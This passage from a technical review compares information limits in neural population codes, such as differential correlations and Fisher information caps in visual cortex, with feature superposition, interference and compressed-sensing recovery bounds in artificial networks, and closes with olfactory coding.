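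Curve fitting has a similar weakness. The formula J = J₀/(1 + eJ₀) can fit a finite stretch of data well even if there is no cap, because neither e nor the way J₀ grows is known in advance. Kafashan and colleagues compared their capped model with one in which information grows linearly without limit. The capped model did better in almost all cases, which is good evidence against linear growth but weaker evidence against growth that slows without stopping, the pattern Moosavi and colleagues found. Stringer and colleagues also estimated a limit, but the curve they fitted has a limit built in.

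The case against a cap is also an extrapolation. Although the recordings contain about 20,000 neurons per mouse, Moosavi and colleagues estimated γ from groups of 1,000 to 2,500. A small amount of differential noise might have little effect in groups of that size and still cap J in much larger ones. In their simulations, the method correctly identified whether information had a cap. But the estimates became less reliable when γ was large, because the quiet directions contained too little signal to measure well.

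Information about the outside world can't grow without limit, because the eye supplies only a finite amount. Moosavi and colleagues acknowledge this limit but leave it out of their theory. However, noise in the eye is a natural source of differential correlations in V1, as in the example of the jittering edge. Their result is therefore better evidence that the cortex adds little noise of this kind than that there is none.

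Le and Wei, in *Split-trial analysis reveals the information capacity of neural population codes*, tried to measure the jitter without extrapolating. They split the recorded neurons in half, trained a decoder on each half and compared the decoders' errors on the same trials. Jitter in the stimulus signal shifts both decoders' estimates in the same direction. If it is the only source of shared error, the covariance of the decoders' errors equals e.

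For the recordings that Moosavi and colleagues used, Le and Wei estimated a jitter of about 0.26 degrees, which would cap J at about 15 per degree squared. They estimated 0.82 degrees for another of Stringer and colleagues' experiments, which used gratings at all orientations. These figures contradict the claim that there is no cap, but reviewers of *Split-trial analysis* questioned the assumption behind them. With a limited number of neurons, both halves may share noise that would average out in a larger population. Training both decoders on the same trials could also make their errors similar.

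Either problem could make the jitter seem larger than it is. The estimate of 0.26 degrees also rose to about 0.6 when Le and Wei used fewer trials, and it was still falling slightly when they used more than 5,000 neurons, so 0.26 degrees is probably best treated as a rough upper limit. For the orientation of large gratings, V1 now seems unlikely to have a cap that 1,000 neurons nearly reach, but it could still have a much higher one.

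### When stronger correlations add bits

So far, "information" has mostly meant J, but noise that lowers J can raise mutual information. Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding*, simulated two neurons with differential correlations, keeping each neuron's own variability constant. Strengthening the correlations always reduced Fisher information, but once the correlations were strong enough, they increased mutual information.

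This is possible because J depends only on how well a decoder can distinguish neighbouring stimuli, whereas I depends on confusions between any stimuli, however far apart. Suppose there are eight equally likely directions of motion, 45 degrees apart. One population indicates the correct direction half the time and each of its two neighbours a quarter of the time. Another indicates the correct direction a quarter of the time, and each of the directions 90, 180 and 270 degrees away from it equally often. The second population is better at fine discrimination because it never confuses neighbouring directions, but it carries 1 bit about the direction while the first carries 1.5.

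Differential correlations can replace confusions between very different directions of motion with confusions between similar ones. As the direction of motion goes through a full circle, the average responses of two neurons trace a curve. Noise along the curve makes neighbouring directions hard to distinguish, but noise across it can push a response towards a distant part of the curve, where it resembles the response to a very different direction. If each neuron's total noise is fixed, more noise along the curve leaves less across it. Mahuas and colleagues attribute the gain in mutual information to the curvature, which Fisher information ignores.

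They found related effects in recordings from a rat's retina, using pairs of neighbouring output cells with positive noise correlations. The noise correlations were similar for three kinds of moving image, but their effect on mutual information differed. The correlations generally reduced it for a flickering checkerboard. For drifting gratings, they increased it in pairs with negative signal correlations and reduced it in pairs with positive ones. They also increased it for randomly moving disks, even though the noise and signal correlations were both positive. As with J, noise correlations with the same sign as the signal correlations are therefore certain to reduce information only when they are weak.

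These comparisons may favour strong correlations, because strong correlations reduce noise entropy when each neuron's variability is fixed. Mahuas and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for pairs of neurons with noise entropy held constant. Strong correlations still increased mutual information, although the point at which they became beneficial changed. This doesn't contradict the result of Ecker and colleagues, which concerns very large populations and a different measure.

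### A limit on precision

If there is a cap, it limits the precision of the information, however many neurons carry it. With J capped at 100, the best linear estimate of an edge's orientation has a standard deviation of at least 0.1 degrees. If all orientations over 180 degrees are equally likely and the errors are Gaussian, an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees provides about 8.8 bits. With a standard deviation of 1 degree, it provides 5.4 bits, which is still enough to distinguish dozens of orientations.

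The difference between a cap and no cap is also smaller than it sounds when measured in bits. When estimates are already precise, doubling J adds only half a bit. If J grows as N^0.52, going from 1,000 neurons to a million adds about 2.6 bits. With independent noise, the same increase in neurons would add about 5 bits, and if the first 1,000 neurons had nearly reached a cap, it would add almost none.

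An information ceiling applies to a particular variable under particular conditions. Noise that looks like a change in orientation might not look like a change in contrast, so a population could have a low ceiling for orientation and a high one for contrast. The ceiling may also depend on how clear the stimulus is. When Kafashan and colleagues increased the contrast of their gratings from 10 to 25 per cent, the recorded neurons carried more information about most pairs of directions in four sessions, and the estimated ceiling rose in three of those sessions.

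Differential noise of any finite strength leaves some information about the stimulus, because J = J₀/(1 + eJ₀) is above zero for any finite e whenever J₀ is above zero. For example, if J₀ is 100 and the jitter has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, J falls to about 0.01.

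## Does interference between features behave like noise?

In a population of neurons, the most harmful noise is the kind that looks like a change in the stimulus. Overlapping features in an artificial network cause a similar problem, because the reading for one feature shifts when another feature changes. If we treat this interference as noise, the formulas for noisy neurons work for linear decoders of superposed features, but they can greatly understate what a non-linear decoder can recover.

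### Signal, interference and residual

The simplest way to read feature i is to project the layer's activity h onto the feature's direction wᵢ. If every direction has length 1, the reading is

wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + wᵢ·ξ,

where the sum covers every feature j other than i. Shi and colleagues call the three parts signal, cross-talk and residual. The signal is the feature's own value. The cross-talk, or interference, is the value of each other feature multiplied by its overlap with feature i. The residual, ξ, is any activity that the features do not explain, including random noise.

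This split assumes that features add up. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From superposition to sparse codes*, using a network that processes images. They added the network's activity for a picture of an elephant to its activity for a picture of a pink ball, and compared the sum with its activity for a picture of both. Across ten such sets of pictures, the match was significantly better than a baseline, but adding the pictures' pixels gave no significant match. With only ten sets, this supports addition as an approximation, not as a general law.

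### The other features as noise

Suppose a decoder is only meant to read feature i. Across many inputs, the other features vary and scatter the activity, much as noise would. Assume that all the features are uncorrelated, that each has variance v, and that there is no residual. The noise covariance is then

Σ = v (WWᵀ − wᵢwᵢᵀ),

where W is the matrix whose columns are the d feature directions.

The amount of interference depends on how the directions are arranged. The most even arrangement is a tight frame, in which the directions cover all m dimensions equally, so that WWᵀ = (d/m) I. The noise variance along wᵢ is then v(d/m − 1), or v(d − m)/m. A one-unit change in the feature moves the activity by wᵢ, so wᵢ takes the place of the slopes f′ in the formula for J. Noise in the other directions is uncorrelated with noise along wᵢ and cannot help to cancel it, so J is one divided by the variance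 along wᵢ:

J = m / (v(d − m)).

The raw reading has an error variance of 1/J. A decoder can reduce this error by using the feature's variance, v, to shrink the reading towards the feature's average. The error variance then falls to 1/(1/v + J), which equals v(d − m)/d. The best linear decoder therefore recovers a fraction m/d of each feature's variance.

With 200 features in 100 dimensions, J is 1/v and the decoder recovers half of a feature's variance. With 1,000 features in the same space, J falls to 0.11/v and the decoder recovers a tenth. If the decoder didn't shrink its estimates toward the average, its error variance in the second case would be nine times the feature's own variance, much worse than always guessing the average.

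No other arrangement does better on average. Shi and colleagues show that any linear decoder's total error over all d features is at least v(d − m), which a tight frame achieves. A layer could instead give 100 features a dimension each and drop the other 900, but the average fraction of variance recovered would still be a tenth.

In the table, "typical overlap" is the root mean square of wᵢ·wⱼ over all the other features.

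| Dimensions, m | Features, d | Typical overlap | J multiplied by v | Variance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.071 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.009 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 1 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 0.011 | 9 | 90% |

The second, third and fourth rows have the same ratio of features to dimensions. Widening the layer shrinks each overlap, but the number of interfering features grows just enough to cancel the improvement. Weak noise correlations build up across a large population of neurons in much the same way.

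The resemblance to differential correlations is close. If the residual is noise with variance r in every direction, then

1/J = r + v(d − m)/m.

This has the same form as 1/J = 1/J₀ + e, with 1/r as the information without interference and v(d − m)/m as the strength of the jitter. Interference limits the information even in a layer with no residual noise, but this limit depends on how many features the layer stores. If d stays at 1,000, adding dimensions weakens the interference, as the last two rows show, and at 1,000 dimensions every feature can have its own dimension. Noise from the eye, by contrast, would limit V1 no matter how many neurons it had.

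### Why interference is not ordinary noise

Interference in a deterministic network is the same each time an input is repeated, so averaging over repeats cannot reduce it. It looks random only across different inputs. This J, unlike ordinary Fisher information, therefore depends on which inputs the researcher includes.

The calculation also assumes some knowledge of the other features' values. If those values were unrestricted, J would be zero in a tight frame whenever d is greater than m, because some combination of the other features could have the same effect as any change in feature i.

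Interference can cause consistent errors as well as scattered ones. *Unconscious biases in neural populations coding multiple stimuli* (Keemink, Tailor and van Rossum, 2018) reports that one stimulus can be read from an idealised population without bias, but that biases arise when several stimuli overlap.

Interference also differs from noise in that it is usually sparse. Suppose a layer with 100 dimensions stores 1,000 features in random directions, and each feature is independently on (1) for one input in 1,000 and otherwise off (0). The reading for feature i has no interference on more than a third of inputs, because no other feature is on. When one other feature is on, it typically shifts the reading by about 0.1, whereas feature i itself shifts it by 1.

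A decoder that reports feature i as on whenever its reading exceeds 0.7 accounts for about 98 per cent of the feature's variance, whereas the best linear decoder accounts for only 10 per cent. The linear decoder has to multiply every reading by the same number, so it can't reduce the frequent small errors without also shrinking the rare large readings that come from the feature itself.

The threshold decoder makes most of its mistakes on rare inputs where several other features are on. Its mistakes are about a dozen times as common as they would be with Gaussian noise of the same variance, because sparse interference is often zero and occasionally large. If each feature is instead on for one input in 100, about ten are on at once, and even the best threshold accounts for only about a third of the variance.

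Interference differs from trial-to-trial noise most importantly in that its source is present in the same activity. Suppose feature j is on, feature i is off, and their overlap is 0.3. The reading is then 1 for j and 0.3 for i. A decoder that first detects j can subtract its contribution from the reading for i, leaving zero. The source of trial-to-trial noise can rarely be identified so clearly from the activity, although an untuned neuron can sometimes help.

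Subtraction works only if the decoder can tell which features are on. Shi and colleagues describe three features in a plane whose directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an overlap of −0.5. If one feature is on with a value of 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers all three features exactly. If two are on, both at 1, their readings are 0.5 each, so the same decoder finds the right features but halves their values. If all three are on equally, their directions cancel and the activity is the same as when all are off, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. Recovery guarantees concern how many features can be on before such collisions become unavoidable.

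Real features are also correlated, and interference from a correlated feature can help decoding. If two features with a correlation of 0.8 share one dimension, the best linear decoder recovers 90 per cent of each feature's variance when they point the same way and 10 per cent when they point in opposite directions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features overlap because they are related. In its example, the features for rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, while those for heads and tails lie along a separate axis. Treating such overlap as noise would discard information about how the features are related.

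### How small networks arrange features

Much of the recent work on superposition builds on *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which trained very small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list. Each value was zero with a set probability and otherwise fell between 0 and 1. The decoder projected the activity onto each feature's direction, added a constant called a bias, and then applied a ReLU, a common non-linear operation in artificial networks that sets negative values to zero.

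Without the ReLU, the networks stored only as many features as they had dimensions. Each additional feature would have reduced one kind of error but added at least as much interference. With the ReLU, networks trained on sparse features stored more. When only one feature is on, the ReLU removes any negative interference, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive interference too. But the bias also lowers the reading for the feature that is on, so the networks compensated with longer feature directions.

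The arrangements were surprisingly regular. Pairs of features often pointed in exactly opposite directions, and others formed triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons or square antiprisms. Separate groups often lay at right angles to one another, which confined the interference to a few features at a time. Elhage and colleagues gave each feature a "dimensionality", meaning its share of a dimension:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

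where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. This is 1/2 in an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle, 3/4 in a tetrahedron, 2/5 in a pentagon and 3/8 in a square antiprism. For these shapes, it equals the fraction m/d from the Fisher calculation. It therefore gives the variance that the best linear decoder would recover from uncorrelated features, although the networks' own decoders could do better.

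The arrangement of features also depended on how they were correlated. Features that occurred together tended to lie at right angles to each other. When space was short, they lay side by side, and when it was shorter still, they merged into one. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. Training therefore placed the interference where it would cause the least error on typical inputs.

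Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this geometry is peculiar to their model. Shi and colleagues note that a simpler model, by Scherlis and others, often puts many features into one large shared block instead of small shapes. That model still supports the importance of sparsity, because it favours sharing dimensions only if the features' kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, is above 3, the value for a Gaussian. A feature that is either on or off passes this threshold if it is on less than about 21 per cent of the time. If the features were Gaussian, as the simplest noise models assume, the model would not benefit from storing them in superposition.

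### Interference on purpose

Someone who knows the feature directions can make all the interference push a reading the same way, whereas noise pushes it up as often as down. This is one possible explanation for adversarial examples, inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network fail. In a layer with d = 1,000 features in m = 100 dimensions, a random change to the feature values typically moves the linear reading for feature i by a tenth of the change's size. A change that alters every feature in proportion to its overlap with i moves the reading by √(d/m) ≈ 3.2 times the change's size.

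Elhage and colleagues found that their networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as superposition formed, and that vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They suggested that a network would have to store fewer features to become robust. Training their networks against attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks 80 per cent as large as the input.

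Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction on image classifiers. They first needed a way to measure superposition without knowing the true features. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large set. They then calculated each direction's share, pᵢ, of the total activation and defined the number of effective features as

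F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Four equally active features give an F of 4. If one of the four accounts for 70 per cent of the activation and the others for 10 per cent each, F is 2.6. Superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. On this account, F is the number of neurons that could hold the features without interference, and a layer with fewer neurons has to compress them with some loss.

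In 100 toy networks that represented 20 features with 5 neurons, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the weights. However, it counts the features in use rather than measuring their overlap, so a value below 1 does not rule out interference. Its value also depends on the size of the autoencoder, so comparisons between similar networks are more reliable than absolute figures.

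Training against attacks raised F to as much as twice its original value on tasks with two classes and lowered it by up to 60 per cent on tasks with ten. Networks with 8 hidden neurons lost effective features on every task, but those with 512 gained them even on tasks with ten classes. A network can therefore become more robust while storing more features per neuron, which is strong evidence against a simple link between superposition and vulnerability.

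Bereska and colleagues also compressed networks that reversed or sorted short sequences. Superposition never rose above one effective feature per neuron, and performance collapsed when they compressed the networks further. They think this happened because these tasks use most features on most inputs. If so, the interference was too frequent to filter out.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found that training against attacks reduced superposition in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. In one experiment, 30 features were strong and 70 were weak, with the strong ones scaled up to 30 times the size of the weak ones. At each of four levels of sparsity, training against attacks made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features.

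This clearly demonstrates one mechanism, but the design made the effect likely. The attacks could be a tenth as large as the average input, and the strong features accounted for most of an input's size, so an attack could be several times larger than any weak feature. Elimadi also chose the range of sparsity in which the effect appeared consistently. The result is compatible with that of Bereska and colleagues, who also found that networks with little spare capacity lose features.

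### Identical features, different activity

Researchers often compare two networks, or a network and a brain, by checking how well a linear combination of one system's activity predicts the other's. Both noise and superposition lower the score. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) analyses pairs of networks that store exactly the same features along unrelated random directions. A linear prediction can use only what a linear decoder can extract from the first network, so it explains a fraction m/d of the variance in the second, where m is the number of dimensions and d is the number of features. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the two networks would score only about 10 per cent.

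Two other common measures compare the pattern of similarities between inputs in one network with the pattern in the other. They give about 9 per cent in the same case. The scores can also put pairs of networks in the wrong order. In simulations, some pairs that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all of them, because the fully matching pairs had to compress their features more.

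A low score caused by noise usually means that some information is missing, but with interference the features may all be recoverable. When Liu and colleagues used a trained non-linear decoder to recover sparse features from one simulated network, those features predicted the other network's activity almost perfectly.

They found a similar but weaker pattern in pairs of trained vision networks. In most comparisons, features from a sparse autoencoder predicted the other network's activity better than the raw activity did. However, they trained each pair's autoencoders jointly, partly to reconstruct one network's activity from the other's features. This would favour the result even without superposition. The calculation also assumes that the two networks' directions are unrelated. Networks with similar training might arrange their features similarly, which would raise their score.

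### Mixing in the cortex

A version of the same problem arises in the cortex when several objects are in view. Many neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in object recognition, respond to two or three objects shown together with roughly the average of their responses to each object alone. Adding an object therefore introduces interference and weakens the signal from the others.

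Orhan and Ma (2014), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, calculated what this costs. In their simplest version, two neurons encode two stimuli:

r₁ = w s₁ + (1 − w) s₂ + noise,
r₂ = (1 − w) s₁ + w s₂ + noise.

In a model with two neurons and two stimuli, each neuron gives weight w to a different stimulus and 1 − w to the other. If w is 1, each neuron encodes one stimulus. If w is 0.5, both encode the same average, and no decoder can separate the stimuli. In between, a decoder can undo the mixing by subtracting one response from the other, but this amplifies the noise. With independent noise, the error variance is 1.9 times its unmixed value when w is 0.8, and 13 times when w is 0.6. If the two neurons' noise has a correlation of 0.9, the increase at w = 0.6 falls from 13 times to 2.2 times, because the subtraction cancels most of the shared noise.

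Orhan and Ma found the same pattern in models with thousands of neurons and realistic noise. Going from no mixing to equal mixing always reduced precision more than doubling the noise variance or halving the neurons' responses did. The loss was greatest for similar stimuli and generally grew as the number of stimuli rose from two to six. Giving neurons different mixing weights made the loss smaller. Orhan and Ma suggest that attention helps mainly by reducing the mixing, so that neurons respond to one stimulus at a time.

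In these models, interference is harmful because it makes other noise worse. Without noise, two neurons could encode two stimuli perfectly at any w except 0.5. Even with noise, mixing does no harm in the two-neuron model if the noise is independent and the weight vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, as in the earlier rotated pair. Averaging cannot produce such vectors because it uses only positive weights. With more features than dimensions, however, a linear decoder makes errors even without noise.

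Neuroscientists also study mixed selectivity, in which one neuron responds to several task variables, such as a cue and the action it calls for. The mixing is linear if the response is a weighted sum of the effects of each variable. It is non-linear if the response to a combination differs from that sum, for instance if the neuron fires only when a particular cue and action occur together. Superposition, defined as a sum of feature directions, corresponds to linear mixing.

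Non-linear mixing can make information easier to read. Two variables that are each 0 or 1 give four possible conditions. If neurons respond to the variables separately or to weighted sums of them, a linear decoder can make 14 of the 16 possible divisions of the conditions into two groups. The other two divisions depend on whether the variables match, as in the earlier encryption example, and the decoder can make them if the same extra neuron is added. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* describes recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex that fit this account. Population activity had more dimensions when neurons mixed conditions non-linearly than when they responded to one condition or to a linear mixture.

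Non-linear mixing can also protect against noise. Johnston (2020) found that populations with this kind of selectivity produced many fewer decoding errors than populations without it that fired the same number of spikes. For example, suppose two variables have ten values each and the population fires ten spikes. If each neuron encodes one value of one variable, two neurons fire five spikes each, and changing one variable moves five spikes to a different neuron. If each neuron encodes one combination of values, the same change moves all ten spikes, so noise is less likely to hide it. But this code needs 100 neurons instead of 20.

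Superposition fits many features into few neurons, which causes interference, whereas a code for combinations uses extra neurons to keep them apart. Orhan and Ma note that this extra separation can also push apart noisy versions of the same stimulus, which makes it harder to respond to them in the same way.

There is some evidence that animals use mixed responses. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice had to combine two visual cues to work out which way to turn for a reward. Neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86 per cent less information about the combination when the mice turned the wrong way. This is a correlation, so the loss of information may not have caused the errors.

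Some neurons in these areas respond to only one variable. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that when monkeys compared numbers, some prefrontal neurons responded only to a number or only to the decision, while others responded to both. Experiments like these vary only a few variables while recording from many neurons, so they can show that cortical neurons mix variables, but not that the cortex stores more variables than it has neurons.

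## Can more variables than neurons be read back?

Interference distorts individual readings, but the features may still be recoverable from a layer's activity as a whole. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that took shape around 2006, gives conditions for recovery and the number of neurons required.

### Fewer measurements than unknowns

Recovering d unknown values usually takes d measurements, just as solving for d unknowns takes d equations. With fewer, many lists of values fit the measurements. But if only one value in a list of a million is nonzero, two measurements are enough. The first is the sum of all the values, and the second is the sum after multiplying each value by its position in the list. If the sums are 5 and 185, the nonzero value is 5 and its position is 185/5 = 37.

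If a list of numbers has at most k nonzero values, 2k suitable linear measurements determine it. Two different lists of this kind could give the same measurements only if every measurement of their difference were zero. The difference has at most 2k nonzero values, and suitable measurements are never all zero for a nonzero list with so few nonzero values.

Schemes this small are sensitive to errors. In the example, an error of 3 in the second total would put the value at position 38. Compressed sensing tolerates errors by using more measurements. Here the measurements are the activities of a layer's m neurons, given by h = Wf, where f lists the d feature values and the columns of the mixing matrix W are the feature directions. The central guarantee is that a layer whose width m is some constant times k log(d/k) is enough to recover exactly every list f with at most k nonzero values.

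The guarantee has two conditions. First, the mixing matrix must roughly preserve the Euclidean length of every sparse list, a property called restricted isometry, so that no two sparse lists produce nearly the same activity. Random matrices of this width almost always have this property. Second, the decoder must use the sparsity. The standard decoder, basis pursuit, finds the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activity. This operation is nonlinear, but a computer can do it efficiently.

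Noise degrades the result gradually. Vompa (2026) notes in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that recovery is stable if the noise stays within a known limit. The error is then at most a fixed multiple of that limit, so halving the limit halves the maximum error. Small values in the rest of the list add error in proportion to their total size.

A code could be even more compact. Specifying which 20 of a million features are active takes 338 bits, which 43 neurons with 256 distinguishable levels each could hold. But Vompa points out that if a code simply lists the active features, one corrupted entry can replace a feature with an unrelated one. When features lie along directions in the activity space, a small error in the activity causes only a small error in the features' values.

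### One neuron and a triangle

For the earlier neuron whose activity is one feature minus another, a rectified decoder, which sets negative numbers to zero, fails only when both features are on. If each is independently on with probability p, this gives each feature an average squared error of p². The feature's variance is p(1 − p), so the decoder accounts for a share

1 − p² / [p(1 − p)] = 1 − p/(1 − p).

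That is 89 per cent when p is 0.1, 99 per cent when p is 0.01 and 99.9 per cent when p is 0.001. The best linear decoder stays at 50 per cent because each feature always contributes half of the neuron's variance. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score from a linear decoder does not show that a feature is absent.

They also compare this neuron with one that stores the first feature perfectly and always reports the second as off. The total squared error is 2p² with sharing and p without it, so sharing is better when p is below one half. This comparison slightly favors sharing, because guessing the second feature's average would give a smaller error than always reporting it as off. If the unshared neuron guesses the average, sharing is better only when p is below one third. But if the shared neuron also uses its best decoder, sharing is better at every p except one half, where the two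 tie.

In the earlier triangle of three features in a plane, turning all three on produces the same activity as turning all three off, and other combinations also share the same activity. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with features that are amounts of red, green and blue light between 0 and 1. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every colour leaves the activity unchanged. White therefore produces the same activity as black, and a salmon colour (1, 0.67, 0.67) produces the same activity as a dark red (0.33, 0, 0).

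The table compares three decoders. The linear one multiplies each raw reading by two thirds, which is the best choice for uncorrelated features that average zero. The last column uses basis pursuit restricted to nonnegative amounts.

| True red, green and blue | Linear | Rectified | Basis pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.67, −0.33, −0.33 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, −0.67 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
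| 1, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.22, −0.11, −0.11 | 0.33, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Basis pursuit subtracts the same amount from all three colours until one of them reaches zero. If one was already zero, the decoded values are exact, so basis pursuit recovers two active features exactly, whereas the rectified decoder halves their values.

Recovery succeeds partly because amounts of light cannot be negative. If they could, one unit each of red and green would produce the same activity as minus one unit of blue. Basis pursuit would return the blue solution because its absolute values add up to 1 instead of 2. Recovery would then be reliable only if no more than one feature were active at a time.

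### What a linear decoder costs

Basis pursuit may be a poor guide to what a network can read, since each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activity. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) therefore separate the claim that a layer stores features along directions from the claim that a linear decoder can read them. Earlier work often treated the two as one. They ask how many neurons a layer needs for a linear decoder to read every feature to within an error ε, on every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1.

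A width of order k² log d is provably enough to read back d features, each to within ε, when k are active at once. If the feature directions are random and the layer is wide enough, every overlap between two directions is smaller than ε/k, so k active features together shift a reading by less than ε. Doubling k requires halving the overlaps, which takes four times as many neurons because random overlaps shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the width.

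Garg and colleagues also prove that the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(d/k). This is harder to prove because a decoder can read a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it. Suppose a layer stores two features along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which overlap substantially. Reading along (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) recovers both perfectly, because each reading direction is perpendicular to the other feature's storage direction. Showing that storage directions overlap therefore doesn't prove that a linear decoder will fail.

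The proof instead uses a table of how strongly each reading direction responds to each stored feature. The entries on the diagonal must be close to 1. The table's rank, the number of independent rows, cannot exceed the number of neurons. A theorem of Noga Alon shows that a table with such a diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If there are too few neurons, every large enough group of features must therefore contain a pair that interferes noticeably. A result from graph theory then implies that at least 2k others interfere with some feature. At least k of them push its reading in the same direction, and an input that activates those k causes an error larger than ε.

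For a million features with 20 active at once, k log(d/k) is about 216 and k² log d is about 5,500, using natural logarithms and omitting constants. The formula for the necessary width gives about 1,445. With 40 active features, the 216 becomes 405 and the 5,500 becomes 22,100. The number of stored features matters much less, since going from a million to a billion with 20 active raises the 216 only to about 355 and the 5,500 to about 8,300.

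These figures are useful for comparing decoders, but they are not estimates of actual widths. With the constants from Garg and colleagues' construction and an allowed error of 0.5, a million features with 20 active would need about 88,000 neurons, which is still about 11 features per neuron.

Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and a non-linear activation to each linear reading does not greatly increase the number of features a layer can store. Their bound requires the decoder to succeed on every input. It is therefore consistent with the one-neuron example, where a rectifier let the decoder do well on average, but the decoder still failed whenever both features were on.

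### Typical inputs are easier

In most combinations of active features, some interference raises a reading and some lowers it. If k features each contribute about 1/√m with random signs, their total is typically about √(k/m). In the worst case, all the contributions have the same sign and the total is k/√m. If the total must stay well below 1, k can grow almost in proportion to m for typical inputs, but only in proportion to √m if the limit must hold for every input.

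In August 2026, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved results of both kinds for features that are either on or off. Their decoder has the same form as the one in Elhage and colleagues' small networks, and it succeeds if it identifies exactly which features are on. If the directions are evenly spread with small overlaps, it almost always succeeds on random inputs with up to about m/log d active features. It can succeed on every input only if at most about √m features are active. With m = 10,000 neurons and d = 1,000,000 features, these formulas give about 720 and 100 active features.

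They found the exact worst-case limit for some especially regular arrangements, in which every pair of directions overlaps by the same amount. With 50 features in 25 neurons, each overlap is one seventh, and the decoder can correctly read any three active features but not every set of four. The paper also shows an input with six active features that the decoder reads correctly.

In September 2026, Vompa proved that even a plain linear decoder needs a width of only order k log d if the set of active features is fixed and the feature directions are random. Here is how this compares with the other results for a million features with 20 active:

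| Decoder and requirement | Width, constants omitted | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit, every input | k log(d/k) | 216 |
| Linear, a fixed active set with high probability | k log d | 276 |
| Linear, every input: necessary | (k²/log k) log(d/k) | 1,445 |
| Linear, every input: sufficient | k² log d | 5,526 |

Without noise, Vompa's bound, with its constants included, gives about 3,100 neurons for a 99 per cent chance that every reading is within 0.5. The amount of noise that the guarantee allows shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log d) as the number of features, d, grows, because more features mean more readings that could go wrong. The variances of noise and interference add, so a layer with more of one can tolerate less of the other.

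This result is consistent with the earlier finding that a linear decoder recovers at most a fraction m/d of the features' variance, only 0.3 per cent here, because the two use different measures of accuracy. Interference typically shifts a reading by about 0.08, well within the allowed 0.5. But each feature is on for only one input in 50,000, so its variance is much smaller than the variance of even these small errors.

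The results for typical inputs depend on assumptions that real networks may not satisfy. Vompa assumes that the directions are random and unrelated to which features are active, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues assume that features turn on independently. But "Christmas" and "December" often occur together, and a network may place them so that each makes the other easier to read. The worst-case bounds are more relevant to unusual combinations that are harder to read, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July", and to inputs designed to cause errors.

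Reading features is also easier than computing new ones from them. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit on networks that compute whether pairs of features are both on. A layer of m neurons can store exponentially many features, but if a network of fixed depth and precision must be configurable to compute any chosen list of pairs, it can produce only about m²/log m outputs. This is because the weights must specify which pairs to compute, and they can hold only a limited amount of information.

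### Smell

Smell is a natural place to look for compressed sensing in animals, because there are far more odorants (molecules with a smell) than types of receptor. *A Robust Feedforward Model of the Olfactory System* (Zhang and Sharpee, 2016) gives a common but disputed estimate that people can perceive about 10,000 odorants. It puts the number of receptor types at about 500 in humans, 1,000 in mice and 50 in fruit flies. *Disorder and the Neural Representation of Complex Odors* (Krishnamurthy, Hermundstad and colleagues, 2022) gives a lower figure for humans, about 300. Natural odours are also sparse. Food odours, for example, typically contain 3 to 40 kinds of molecule.

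Each receptor neuron usually has one type of receptor, and neurons with the same type connect to the same glomerulus, a small cluster of connections. The glomeruli send signals to a much larger group of neurons, called Kenyon cells in insects. This anatomy resembles compression followed by expansion, but basis pursuit would be slow for a brain because it usually takes many rounds of adjustment.

Zhang and Sharpee proposed a decoder that needs only one pass. In their model, each odorant activates a random set of glomeruli, and a glomerulus is active if at least one of its odorants is present. Each neuron in the next layer stands for one odorant and fires only if all that odorant's glomeruli are active. The decoder never misses an odorant that is present, but it can report an absent one if other odorants activate all its glomeruli.

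With K odorants in the mixture, M glomeruli, and a probability p that a given odorant activates a given glomerulus, the chance of falsely detecting an absent odorant is about

[1 − p(1 − p)^K]^M.

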